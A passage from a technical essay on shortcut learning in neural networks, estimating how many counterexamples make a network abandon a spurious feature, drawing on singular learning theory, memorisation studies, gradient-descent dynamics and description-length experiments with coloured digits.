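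Suppose the evidence from the bird is a single number, normally distributed around +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds with a standard deviation of 0.5. A classifier that uses only this number is correct 97.7% of the time. The best classifier that also uses the background has the following accuracy on breaking examples.

| Share of breaking examples | Accuracy on them |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 38% |
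| 0.1% | 61% |
| 1% | 80% |
| 5% | 90% |
| 50% | 98% |

With two competitors and a clean feature, the formula predicted that accuracy would jump from near zero to near perfect within two or three examples. Here the same rise takes at least a thousandfold change in the share. A gradual curve in an experiment is therefore evidence against Bayesian reasoning only if the intended feature is clean.

Networks may keep both features even when the intended one is clean. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* proves that the shortcut dominates, but only for the case where the share of counterexamples shrinks towards zero as the inputs get larger. When the share stays constant, the paper's preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the exclusive-or too and keeps the shortcut in a separate group of units. Each training step used fresh data, so the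 network had no repeated examples to memorise.

### Why memorising leads to a critical share

Sagawa and colleagues analysed memorisation and noise together in their 2020 paper on large networks. Their theoretical model is a linear classifier with three kinds of input. The intended feature equals the label (+1 or −1) plus noise. The shortcut feature equals the shortcut attribute plus much less noise. The remaining N features, where N is large, are pure noise.

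The noise features make memorising possible. Each training example's N noise features form a vector, and when N is much larger than the number of examples, these vectors are nearly at right angles. Adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to the weights therefore changes the prediction on that example but barely affects the others. Sagawa and colleagues count an example as memorised when this multiple exceeds a set threshold.

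With so many noise features, countless settings of the weights fit every training example. If gradient descent runs for long enough, it approaches the max-margin classifier. Up to scale, this is the setting with the smallest squared norm (the sum of the squared weights) that gets every example right by a margin of at least 1. Each memorised example adds to the squared norm, so gradient descent favours memorising as few as possible. The squared norm acts here as a fixed penalty per memorised example, and a normal prior on the weights penalises it in the same way, although it is not the free energy.

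Two propositions compare the costs. Write s² for the typical squared length of a noise vector, and A, B and C for positive constants.

- Proposition 1 concerns classifiers that ignore the intended feature. The shortcut fits all the ordinary examples, so only the m breaking ones need memorising. Some classifier of this kind has a squared norm of at most A + Bm/s².
- Proposition 2 concerns classifiers that ignore the shortcut. The intended feature is noisy, so a constant fraction of all n examples need memorising. Every classifier of this kind has a squared norm of at least Cn/s².

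The shortcut has the lower combined loss and complexity when A + Bm/s² is less than Cn/s², where m is the number of breaking examples and n is the size of the dataset. Both solutions have to memorise something, and the amount grows with m for the shortcut and with n for the other solution. For large n the constant A stops mattering and the condition becomes m/n < C/B, so the threshold is a share of the dataset. A fixed number of breaking examples will always fall below it once the dataset is large enough.

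The free-energy version with a penalty c per memorised example has the same form. If the intended feature is misleading on a fraction e of the data, the intended solution has to memorise about en examples and the shortcut has to memorise m, so the two are equally probable at m* = en + Δλ/c. This is the constant count derived earlier when e = 0, but with any noise the count grows with n, and the critical share m*/n tends to e as n grows.

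Theorem 1 extends the argument from these two extremes to every classifier that fits the training data. It requires the following.

- At most one training example in 2,001 is breaking, and there are at least 100 of them. The training set therefore has at least 200,100 examples.
- The noise in the intended feature has a variance of at least 1. The feature alone then gives the wrong label at least 16% of the time.
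- The noise in the shortcut feature has a variance of at most 1/(16 log(100 n_maj)), where n_maj is the number of ordinary examples. For the smallest permitted dataset this is about 0.004.
- s² is at most n_maj/600².

Under these conditions, once N is large enough, the worst-group error of the max-margin classifier is at least 2/3 with high probability, compared with 1/2 for random guessing. Without noise features, at a share of 1 in 2,001 and with an infinitely large dataset, the error is below 1/4. This second result applies only to training that gives the minority groups extra weight.

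The theorem gives a share of breaking examples at which the shortcut is certain to win, but the share needed to defeat it may be far higher. If that share were near the intended feature's 16% error rate, a dataset of 200,100 examples would need about 32,000 breaking ones. The result still differs greatly from the simple formula's, since a training set of about two billion examples could contain a million breaking ones and satisfy the theorem's condition on the share.

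How the counterexamples are added also matters. In the simple formula, counting a counterexample ten times multiplies its contribution to the loss gap by ten. The max-margin classifier doesn't change, because it depends on which examples are in the data, not on their weights.

Proposition 2 requires noise in the intended feature, but the general result does not. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) set out to explain failures on tasks where the intended feature predicts the label perfectly. In the simplest such task, every example is one of four points, one for each combination of label and shortcut. The max-margin classifier for this task ignores the shortcut as long as each point appears at least once, so one breaking example per label is enough.

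Nagarajan and colleagues found that a max-margin classifier needs a larger norm to fit more handwritten digits, possibly because larger samples contain more odd-looking ones. Using the digit's shape to fit only the few counterexamples to the shortcut therefore takes a much smaller norm than using it to fit every example. The classifier with the smallest norm uses the shortcut for the majority and the shape for the exceptions.

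They prove that the weight on the shortcut is at least 1 − 2√r, where r is the norm needed to fit the minority divided by the norm needed to fit all the examples. If r is below 1/16, the weight is above one half, and reversing the shortcut feature makes the classifier misclassify an example it had got right by a margin of 1. They do not give a formula for r. If the squared norm grew in proportion to the number of examples, r would be the square root of the share of breaking examples, and any share below 1 in 256 would guarantee this failure. So even a clean feature can have a critical share if some examples are harder to fit than others.

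### Memorised minorities in trained networks

If networks keep the shortcut and memorise the exceptions, they should be accurate on the minority groups in training and inaccurate on new examples from the same groups. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) measures memorisation by how much the prediction on an example depends on having that example in the training set, and shows that a large gap between training and test accuracy implies that the model has memorised many labels.

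Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found some very large gaps. They trained an 18-layer image network from random weights on several tasks with 800 training images each. In the versions below, 16 of the 800 images were breaking examples, eight for each label.

| Task | Shortcut feature | Worst group, training | Worst group, test |
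|---|---|---|---|
| Is the small square bright? | Brightness of the background | 100% | 1.8% |
| Is the person smiling? | Opacity of a watermark | 12.5% | 7.3% |
| Is the person blond? | Gender | 100% | 38.2% |
| Does the tissue contain cancer? | Colour cast of the hospital's images | 100% | 9.2% |

Seven of the nine models classified every training image correctly and scored between 1.0% and 42.1% on the worst test group. A network that had failed to learn the task would score about 50%, so the scores near zero suggest that the networks used the shortcut. Gender is the most complicated of these shortcut features, and the network relied on it least, which is consistent with a smaller complexity gap requiring fewer counterexamples. But this comparison uses only one trained network per task, and the intended features also differ between tasks.

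*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that a pretrained network, after further training on Waterbirds, reached 47.8% accuracy in training and 35.7% in testing on landbirds on water, and 69.6% and 57.0% on waterbirds on land. These gaps of about 12 points are much larger than those on the majority groups, which were under 1.5. Memorising still explains only a small part of the test errors on the minority groups, because the network also got many of their training images wrong. Switching off up to three channels, chosen by how strongly they affected the loss, changed training accuracy by up to 12 points on a minority group and by at most about 2 on the majority groups.

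Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, blurred the training images after training had finished. This changed the network's answer on about 70% of the minority images, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Kumar attributes the difference to memorising, but blurring removes the bird's details and leaves the background's colours, so a network that had recognised the bird properly might also change its answer. The same network got 57.3% of new waterbirds on land right, which memorising alone cannot explain. The experiment is a single run on one dataset.

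Bayat and colleagues directly estimated how much a model's prediction for each Waterbirds image depends on having that image in the training set. They found that the dependence is stronger in the minority groups.

The most direct test is to remove what the network has memorised. Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) did this in *FairDropout*, using CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1% of the training images show blond men. They first searched for the smallest set of units whose removal changed the network's answer on a given image. This set was smaller for images of blond men than for other images. When they switched off the units for one blond man at a time, accuracy on new images from the worst-performing group rose in about 75% of cases.

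They then trained a network in which all images shared some units and each image also had a few others assigned to it. With all units on, worst-group accuracy levelled off at around 45%, much as in ordinary training. When they switched off the assigned units for testing, it rose to around 80%. The shared units must therefore have learned enough about hair colour to classify most blond men correctly. This result fits a network that uses both features and memorises some exceptions better than one that relies only on the shortcut and a list of memorised exceptions.

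## Whether trained networks follow the free-energy ranking

The critical count is the number of counterexamples at which the Bayesian posterior switches from the shortcut to the intended solution, but gradient descent may stop at a solution with almost no posterior probability. Several groups have compared gradient descent with the posterior in models small enough that they could identify the competing solutions and measure the loss and λ of each.

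### Estimating λ from nearby weights

These studies estimate λ with versions of the method of Lau and colleagues. It starts from the trained weights w* and runs stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with random noise added to every step. The noise makes the weights wander, and a penalty on distance keeps them near w*. Carroll and colleagues give the estimate as

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the visited weights − loss at w*)

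where the loss is per example and β, often set to 1/log n, controls how far the weights wander. In a regular model each weight adds about 1/(2nβ) to the average loss, so the estimate comes to half the number of weights, as it should. A weight that can change freely adds nothing.

With 10,000 examples, nβ is about 1,086. If the average loss of the weights visited around the shortcut solution is 0.200 nats per example higher than that of the trained weights, the estimated complexity is 217. If the increase is 0.218 nats for the intended solution, its estimated complexity is 237. The complexity gap of 20 therefore depends on a difference of 0.018 nats between two noisy averages.

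In the worked example, the critical count m* is twice the complexity gap Δλ, so any error in the gap causes twice that error in m*. If the two complexity estimates have independent errors of 5%, the gap is 20 ± 16 and the critical count is 40 ± 32.

An error that affects both estimates in the same way changes the critical count less. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, estimated λ for linear networks, where its exact value is known. The curve fitted to the estimates was about 13% below the theoretical one. If the estimates for both solutions were 13% too low, the critical count would be 35 instead of 40.

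Estimates of λ can also be negative, which is impossible for the true value. Chen and colleagues got negative estimates at the most degenerate solutions of their small network, although ranking the solutions by these estimates still gave the right order.

The method also needs trained weights at each solution, so if training always produces the shortcut, an experimenter has no intended solution to measure. Training a second network on balanced data would supply one, but λ depends on the data, so it has to be estimated on the original training set, where the second network's weights may not be at a minimum of the loss.

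### The order in which training visits solutions

Chen and colleagues compared the posterior and gradient descent on the same network, which compresses six inputs into two dimensions. To find when the posterior switches from pentagon to hexagon, they sampled from the posterior at a range of dataset sizes, with ten datasets per size, and classified each sample by the polygon its weights formed. Below about 400 examples, the classification became too uncertain to compare with the theory.

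They then trained the network by gradient descent on 1,000 examples, starting with weights close to a square. The loss fell in steps. On each plateau the weights were near one of the solutions identified in the theory, and each drop in loss came with a rise in the estimated λ. The longest sequence they report passes through two versions of the square, then the pentagon, then a variant of the pentagon with a positive bias for the unused sixth input.

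Chen and colleagues never saw training go from the pentagon to the hexagon. At 1,000 examples, the free-energy formula with their correction for the prior favours the hexagon over the plain pentagon by 7.4 nats, or about 1,700 to 1. The pentagon variant has the same λ as the hexagon (8.5) but a higher loss (0.062 against 0.048), so to leading order the formula favours the hexagon over it at every dataset size. They point out that a switch in the posterior need not show up in training if the two solutions are far apart or separated by a region of high loss.

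A network that has learned a shortcut could get stuck in the same way. With more than m* breaking examples, nearly all the posterior probability might be on the intended solution while the weights stay where they are. Chen and colleagues hypothesize that whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same move at some dataset size. Their calculations support this for most of the moves they saw and are inconclusive for two. But the hypothesis doesn't rule out a stuck network. Predicting a trained network's threshold from m* requires the converse, that training moves whenever the posterior does, and the pentagon is a counterexample.

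*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern of falling loss and rising λ in a task that resembles shortcut learning. The paper extends the theory to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to act from rewards instead of labels. The network controls a mouse on an 11-by-11 grid and earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese quickly. In some episodes the cheese is in the top left corner, and in the others its position is random. Heading for the corner is a shortcut, and an episode with the cheese elsewhere corresponds to a breaking example.

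In the illustrated run, about a third of the episodes had the cheese fixed in the corner. The mouse first learned to move up or left with equal probability. It then headed for the corner, passing through the cheese when it could do so without a detour. Finally, it went straight to the cheese wherever it was. At each change, the regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward) fell sharply and the estimated λ rose.

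Elliott and colleagues calculate the critical number of episodes n* with the formula for labelled data, replacing log loss with regret, so n*/log n* equals Δλ divided by ΔG, the difference in average regret. However, the units of reward are arbitrary. Doubling every reward doubles ΔG and halves n*/log n*, so the formula gives no definite number of episodes until someone decides how much a unit of reward should count. They therefore predict the pattern of the stages in trained networks but not their timing, and they leave open the exact relation between their posterior and gradient descent.

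Two of their measurements show limits on how precisely a critical count can be computed. The estimate of λ in the first stage was 28.4 ± 5.7 across 25 runs. If the estimates for two solutions each had that much spread, the complexity gap would be uncertain by about 8 and the critical count in the worked example by about 16. In the last stage, the estimate drifted down in every run while the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. The same behaviour can therefore have different values of λ depending on how the weights produce it, so the complexity gap between two behaviours isn't a single number.

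### Changing the data to change the winner

Adding breaking examples changes the training data, so experiments that vary the data give more direct evidence about the critical count than experiments that follow a single training run.

Carroll and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network used for language models, on a regression task. Each training sequence contains 16 pairs of an input x and a noisy output y, generated by a hidden linear rule with eight coefficients. The network has to predict each y from the pairs before it. For all but one network, the rules came from a fixed list of M rules, with M ranging from 1 to 32,768. The remaining network got a new rule for every sequence.

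A network can do this well in two ways. The general solution estimates the coefficients from the pairs and works for any rule. The specialised solution finds which of the M listed rules best explain the pairs. It has a lower loss on the training data, but the network has to store the list.

Networks trained with 128 or fewer rules (M) ended at the specialised solution, those with 362 or more ended at the general one, and those with 182 or 256 ended somewhere between. For M from 16 to 128, the networks first approached the general solution and then left it for the specialised one.

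The free-energy formula explains this qualitatively. As the list grows, the specialised solution's advantage in loss shrinks and its complexity should increase, so the general solution should last longer. The estimates of complexity, λ, mostly agree with this prediction. The specialised solution's λ rose with M and exceeded the general solution's λ at around the point where networks began to pass through the general solution first.

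Unexpectedly, the estimate stopped rising above M = 32, even though the list at M = 128 is four times as long. If every stored rule added the same amount to λ, as the earlier calculation assumed for memorised exceptions, the estimate should have kept growing. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the networks had learned only a rough version of the specialised solution. In that case, λ cannot be calculated by adding a fixed amount for each stored rule. Extrapolating the increase per rule from short lists would have overstated λ for long ones and given the wrong critical count.

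The threshold at 362 rules is also a problem for the theory. The specialised solution has the lower loss at every finite M, so with enough data the posterior must concentrate on it, but the networks above the threshold kept the general solution until training ended. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the cause could be limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the ability to keep learning, or a real difference between training and the posterior, but they could not tell which.

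In *Patterning*, George Wang and Daniel Murfet studied a case closer to breaking examples. They trained transformers to judge whether a string of brackets is properly nested. Every training string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets was also properly nested, so a network could get perfect training accuracy just by counting. The test strings had equal numbers of each bracket but in the wrong order, such as "))((", so a network that counts gets them all wrong. Any one of these strings would have been a breaking example if it had been in the training set.

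Wang and Murfet added no such strings. They estimated how giving more weight to each training string would change λ for the counting and nesting rules, and found two kinds of string that should affect the rules differently. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings have nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but for most of their length more brackets have been closed than opened. They then made two datasets, one with extra strings of each kind, and trained 100 networks on each.

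| Training data | Intended change | Estimated change in λ | Mean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | | 31.0% |
| More "almost nested" strings | Raise λ for nesting | Rose for nesting, negligible for counting | 0.4% |
| More "almost equal" strings | Raise λ for counting | Fell for both, much more for nesting | 49.7% |

Both rules classify all the added strings correctly, so the strings contribute nothing to the loss gap. Yet adding one kind of string nearly eliminated the nesting rule, and adding the other made it more common. Real breaking examples therefore probably change the complexity gap too, an effect the formula for m* leaves out.

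The change in complexity looks hard to predict. The "almost equal" strings had the desired effect on accuracy, but through a change in λ that Wang and Murfet had not expected. They suggest that the change to the data was too large for their method, which assumes small changes.

Both rules fit the original data equally well, so with 10,000 training strings and a complexity gap of only 1, the posterior odds would be 10,000 to 1 and practically every network should learn the same rule. Instead, the networks split. If a mean accuracy of 31% means that about 31 networks in 100 learned nesting, the odds were 2.2 to 1 against it, which at 10,000 strings corresponds to a complexity gap of 0.09. The split depends on the random starting weights and the design of the network, so it is more likely that the starting weights decide many of the runs than that the gap is this small.

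If starting weights decide many of the runs, the switch should be more gradual in trained networks than in the posterior. Networks trained on the same data would end up on both sides over a much wider range of counts than the two or three examples within which the posterior switches, and λ would shift the proportion on each side. Wang and Murfet treat the link between training and the posterior as a hypothesis and count their results as further evidence for it. The results support a link in the direction of the effect, but not in its size.

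### How long the switch takes

Even when training moves to the solution with the lower free energy, it can take a long time. The best-known case is grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and only much later starts to do well on new examples.

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Ben Cullen and colleagues trained a two-layer network to add numbers modulo 53 (so that 50 + 5 gives 2), using 100 random seeds. Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately, but accuracy on new sums stayed low for a long time. The estimated λ rose, then fell as accuracy on new sums improved. They interpret this as a move from a complex solution that memorises to a simpler one that generalises and has higher posterior probability.

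The evidence for that order comes mainly from the estimates, because the exact formulas in the same paper do not establish it. For the 1,024 hidden units in this experiment, the formulas give a λ of at most about 27,000 for the memorising solution and about 81,000 for a typical generalising one. These numbers aren't comparable, because the first assumes frozen first-layer weights, and a trained network may use far fewer distinct units than it has.

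Cullen and colleagues use formulas for λ to study which solution is preferred, and estimates of λ during training to study when training reaches it. Lakkapragada tested whether the size of the change in free energy predicts how long a network takes to switch. The idea comes from chemistry, where the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on an energy.

Of 500 networks trained to add modulo 53, only 168 grokked. Among those, the time to grok was related to the change in free energy in the expected direction, but that change explained little of the variation in that time. In a second test, on 60 small networks of the kind that Chen and colleagues studied, the sign of the slope depended on how Lakkapragada detected the transitions, so the test was inconclusive.

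A weak relation is not surprising, because the energy in the chemical law is the height of the barrier a reaction has to cross, and the energy difference between the start and the end is a poor guide to that height. Lakkapragada leaves measuring such barriers to future work. Until someone can measure them, free energy gives no estimate of the waiting time.

The 332 networks that never grokked are the more useful result for counting breaking examples. An experimenter trains each network for a limited time and then measures its accuracy on the minority groups, so the experiment finds the number of counterexamples that makes a network switch within that time. That number could be well above m* even if every network would eventually switch.

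### Weights that matter only slightly

Another objection is that λ is the wrong quantity for real networks. It is defined in the limit where the tolerance ε shrinks to zero, but n examples only narrow ε to about 1/n. A weight whose effect is smaller than 1/n therefore has about the same posterior as a weight with no effect. If networks are simple mainly because many weights have tiny effects, they need not be exactly singular, and the limiting value of λ may apply only to datasets far larger than anyone could collect.

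Suppose a solution has 100 weights, and moving the k-th weight by a distance x raises the average loss by e^(−k)x²/2. Every weight affects the loss, so λ is 50, but the hundredth weight starts to matter only at about 10^43 examples. With 10,000 examples, only about the first nine matter. Under a normal prior of width 1, the exact complexity penalty is then about 20 nats, while λ log n is 460.

Lakkapragada's experiments may contain a real case. They included polynomials of up to about degree 1,000, fitted on inputs between −1 and 1 or on narrower ranges. The estimates of λ were below the theoretical value of about half the degree, and even lower on the narrower ranges. A likelier reason than the one Lakkapragada gives is that the high powers contribute almost nothing. At x = 0.5, for example, the hundredth power is about 10^−30. Lakkapragada says that different coefficients can give the same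 function on a limited range, but polynomials that agree on an interval have identical coefficients.

The objection matters less for estimated values of λ than for theoretical ones. The estimator measures how much the loss rises at the actual dataset size, so it leaves out weights whose effect is too small to matter at that size. In the example with 100 weights, it would return about 3.2. Multiplying by log n gives a penalty of 30 nats, which is 50% above the true 20 but much closer than the 460 given by the theoretical λ. The result is too high because the penalty accumulates as n grows, and λ̂ was lower at smaller n.

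The objection does undermine extrapolation to other dataset sizes. Between 10,000 and 1,000,000 examples, the penalty here rises from 20 nats to 45, whereas under the standard formula it would rise by only 50%. A critical count based on such penalties would more than double. That is still a very small increase for a hundredfold increase in data, so the prediction that the count depends only weakly on n still holds.

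### A preference for shortcuts without a posterior

The strongest alternative to the free-energy account explains the same preference by the steps of gradient descent alone. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, by Tyler LaBonte and Vidya Muthukumar, uses examples made of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or of the first two numbers, and the third is the shortcut feature.

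A hidden unit can immediately improve most predictions by putting more weight on the third number, whatever its other weights are. To learn the exclusive-or, it needs the right combination of weights on the first two numbers, and with random starting weights the initial gradient toward that combination is smaller by a factor of about √d. Both features grow exponentially at first, so the shortcut's head start is decisive. Once the network is confident on most examples, those examples produce hardly any gradient, and the exclusive-or almost stops growing.

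LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if the share of breaking examples shrinks faster than 1/log d, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority as d increases, even after enough steps to learn the exclusive-or on its own.

The theorem covers cases where the posterior should already favour the exclusive-or. Four hidden units can compute it using about 4d weights in total, so in a network that isn't too wide, Δλ can't be much more than 2d. The critical count is then at most of order d log n. The theorem assumes very large batches (the sets of examples used for each step), so if the share of breaking examples is, for example, 1/(log d)², the number in a single batch exceeds the critical count by a factor that grows with d. Gradient descent still ends this stretch of training with the shortcut.

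The network may not stay at the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar also solve a simplified version of the later dynamics for a single unit, with the share s of breaking examples held constant. The shortcut feature stops growing when the unit's confidence in it reaches log((1 − s)/s) nats, the confidence of a hedged shortcut. The breaking examples then make the exclusive-or feature grow exponentially, at a rate of 2s(1 − s) log((1 − s)/s), until it overtakes the shortcut.

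The values in the table come from their solution, with the learning rate (0.05) and batch size (5,000) of their simulations. The calculation assumes that the exclusive-or feature has a size of 0.001 when the shortcut settles, which is roughly its size at the start of those simulations.

| Share of breaking examples | Steps until the exclusive-or overtakes | Breaking examples seen by then |
|---|---|---|
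| 10% | 370 | 185,000 |
| 1% | 1,700 | 84,000 |
| 0.1% | 11,400 | 57,000 |
| 0.01% | 87,000 | 44,000 |

Making breaking examples a thousand times rarer changes the number the network sees before it switches by a factor of only about four. Every example in the simulations was new. If an experimenter instead passes repeatedly through a fixed dataset of n examples, and the same equations hold, each breaking example counts once per pass. If the number of passes is the same for every dataset size, the critical count would then hardly depend on n, as the free-energy formula predicts. Fixing the number of steps instead would make the critical share constant.

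A count that stays nearly the same as the dataset grows is weaker evidence for the posterior than it first appears, because the simplified dynamics, which involve no posterior, can produce it too. In those dynamics, halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps needed to switch, and smaller starting weights also delay the switch, whereas the formula for the critical count m* includes neither quantity. An experiment that varies the number of breaking examples, such as one with coloured digits, could distinguish the two accounts if it were repeated at several learning rates with the same number of passes. If networks switch at a higher count when the learning rate is lower, the dynamics are setting the threshold.

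## A direct comparison of predicted and observed crossovers

Marty and colleagues calculated the dataset size at which a network trained on coloured digits should switch from one feature to another, then trained networks to see where the switch happened. They measured complexity as description length, the number of bits it takes to transmit a predictor, so the calculation doesn't require an estimate of λ.

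### Bits for the predictor and bits for the labels

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the images, but only the sender has the labels. In a *two-part code*, the sender first transmits a predictor and then transmits the labels with its help. A label to which the predictor gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is its log loss in bits instead of nats. For N examples the total is

L + Nℓ

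where L is the number of bits for the predictor and ℓ is its average loss per label. Marty and colleagues model training as a search for the predictor with the smallest total. On small datasets L matters most and a simple predictor wins. On large ones Nℓ matters most and an accurate predictor wins. The two are equal when N is the difference in L divided by the difference in ℓ. This is the trade-off behind the critical count m*, with description length replacing λ log n.

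The hard part is finding L. The obvious method is to count the bits needed to store the network's weights, but *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) shows how poorly this works. For MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, storing a network's weights as 32-bit numbers takes more than 8.6 million bits, while sending the labels without a network takes only 199,000. The network in the coloured-digit experiment has about 850,000 weights, which take 27 million bits at that precision. The whole dataset has only 280,000 labels of one bit each, so by this measure learning any rule with the network would take more bits than sending the labels directly.

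*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) constructs a better two-part code, in which a solution's code length is the negative logarithm of the fraction of weight space that performs about as well. By the definition of λ, this length is roughly λ log n nats at a tolerance of 1/n, so the free energy can be read as a two-part code length. Marty and colleagues instead use a method that needs only learning curves.

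### Complexity as an area

The method is *prequential coding*, which transmits the labels in blocks and never transmits the weights.

1. The sender encodes the first block of labels with an untrained network, at about one bit per label if there are two classes.
2. Sender and receiver each train the same network, from the same starting weights, on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender encodes the next block with the trained network. The number of bits is the network's loss on examples it has not trained on.
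4. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until no labels remain.

The receiver can then train the final network from the labels, so the message in effect carries both the labels and the network. The labels would have taken fewer bits if the receiver had started with the final network, and the difference serves as the network's description length. On a plot of loss against the number of examples, this is the area between the learning curve and its final level. A predictor is simple in this sense if the network learns it from few examples. Blier and Ollivier used prequential coding to compress the MNIST labels to 4,100 bits, with a network that had 99.5% test accuracy.

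In the following invented example, one network is given only digit shapes and another only colours. Colour agrees with the label on 75% of examples, so the colour network's loss cannot fall below 0.81 bits per label. The digit network's loss ends at 0.15. "Excess" is the loss above the final level, summed over the block.

| Labels sent | Trained on | Digit loss per label | Digit excess | Colour loss per label | Colour excess |
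|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 1.00 | 85 | 1.00 | 19 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.95 | 80 | 0.83 | 2 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.90 | 150 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.70 | 220 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 801–1,600 | 800 | 0.45 | 240 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 1,601–3,200 | 1,600 | 0.25 | 160 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Total excess (bits) | | | 935 | | 21 |

The digit predictor takes 914 more bits to describe and saves 0.66 bits per label, so the totals are equal at about 1,385 examples. A quarter of those, 346, are breaking examples.

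But a learner could also stop at a half-learned digit predictor. Marty and colleagues account for this by cutting the learning curve off early, which gives a predictor with a higher loss and a shorter description. The digit network trained on 400 examples loses 0.70 bits per label, and the area between the learning curve and that level is only 95 bits. Its predicted crossover with colour comes at about 673 examples, 168 of which break the shortcut, so allowing half-learned predictors halves the predicted threshold.

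Their prediction uses the lowest total over all these intermediate predictors, which they call the envelope. For a smooth learning curve, the best predictor for N examples is the one trained on N examples. Its description length is the area under the curve up to N, minus N times its final loss. Encoding the labels adds N times the final loss back, so the total is the whole area under the curve up to N, provided that the network does as well on the original images as on those with a single feature. The predicted crossover is therefore the dataset size beyond which a network trained on digits alone has accumulated less loss than one trained on colours alone. In the example, both have accumulated 566 bits at 673 examples.

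Treating the area as a description length is partly a heuristic. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the same subtraction and describes it as convenient for crude estimates but not rigorous. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the excess loss is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights, measured relative to the weights the training algorithm tends to produce. This bound is of limited help because the crossover depends on the difference between two areas, and upper bounds on two quantities don't bound their difference.

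### Digits, colours and watermarks

The images come from EMNIST, a larger version of MNIST with 280,000 digits. The task is to tell whether a digit is at least 5. Each image has three features and belongs to one of two *environments*, which differ in how the features other than the digit relate to the label.

- The digit's shape is the intended feature. Flipping some labels at random makes it less reliable.
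- The digit's colour depends on the label and the environment. In the first environment, label 0 is green and label 1 is red, and in the second these are reversed. If the second environment is rarer, colour is a shortcut and the images from that environment are its breaking examples.
- The watermark is a pattern of 32 black or white pixels in the last column of the image. Each environment has its own bank of K random patterns. A network that has memorised all 2K patterns can identify the environment and then infer the label from the colour.

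Marty and colleagues used a plain network with two hidden layers of 256 units, which takes each image as a list of 3,072 numbers. To get the predicted crossover, they trained it on versions of the data with every feature except one shuffled, and computed the envelopes from the learning curves. To get the observed crossover, they trained it on the original data at a range of sizes. They averaged ten runs at each size up to 500 examples and three runs at each larger size, with a new random subset and new starting weights for each run. They then shuffled one feature at a time across the test images and recorded how far accuracy fell. The observed crossover is the dataset size at which shuffling the second feature starts to lower accuracy more than shuffling the first.

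**Scenario A** is ordinary shortcut learning. The minority environment supplies 25% of the images, no labels are flipped, and there are no watermarks. Networks relied on colour when trained on small datasets and on digit shape when trained on larger ones, and they switched at the dataset size the envelope predicted. The paper plots the crossover sizes without listing them, but a crossover at N images means N/4 breaking examples, so 1,000 images would mean 250. With a converged colour predictor and a perfect digit predictor, each breaking example offsets about 3.2 bits, or 2.2 nats, of extra description length. That is half the 4.6 nats of the earlier worked example, because a shortcut that is wrong a quarter of the time can reduce its loss by making much less confident predictions.

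In **Scenario B**, the intended feature is the simpler of the two. The environments are equally common, so colour alone doesn't predict the label. Marty and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels, which limits digit shape to 85% accuracy, and used 50 watermarks per environment. They assigned colours after flipping the labels, so colour and watermark together predict every label, including the flipped ones. Using both saves 0.61 bits per label compared with reading the digits perfectly, but it requires memorising 100 patterns and combining them with colour. Reliance on digit shape peaked at intermediate dataset sizes, then fell as the networks moved to the watermarks. The watermarks would not help in a new environment with unfamiliar patterns, so more data made the networks less robust.

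The scenarios suggest a *robustness window* in the amount of data. Below a lower limit the network uses the simple shortcut, and above an upper limit it uses the complicated one. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the amount of data can sometimes work as regularisation. Collecting more of the same kind of data to get enough counterexamples to the colour shortcut could pass the upper limit too.

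But the evidence for the two limits comes from separate tasks. Scenario A has no watermarks and Scenario B has no usable colour shortcut, so neither series goes from colour to digits to watermarks. In a task with all three, the digit predictor might not win at any dataset size. Suppose the colour predictor takes 20 bits and loses 0.81 bits per label, the digit predictor takes 920 bits and loses 0.36 per label, and the watermark predictor takes 5,000 bits and has zero loss. The digit predictor then wins between 2,000 and about 11,300 examples. If the watermark predictor took only 1,500 bits, it would overtake the colour predictor at about 1,830 examples, and the digit predictor would never win.

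### How close the agreement is

Marty and colleagues' released code varies three settings: the share of flipped labels, the strength of the colour correlation and the number of watermarks. When colour was less reliable, the model switched from colour to digits at a smaller dataset size. Flipping more labels also made the switch from digits to watermarks happen at a smaller size, while adding watermarks delayed it. (One figure caption gives the opposite direction for the number of watermarks, but the paper's text and equations agree on a delay.) Across all configurations, the predicted and observed crossovers have a correlation of 0.976.

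That figure pools both scenarios, so it may overstate the theory's accuracy. If crossovers are generally much larger in one scenario than in the other, that difference raises the overall correlation even if the theory ranks configurations poorly within each scenario. For two scenarios of equal size whose averages are six within-scenario standard deviations apart, a correlation of 0.76 within each would give 0.976 overall.

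Doubling every prediction would also leave the correlation unchanged, so a correlation can't show whether the predictions have the right scale. The points lie close to the line where predicted and observed sizes are equal, which is stronger evidence.

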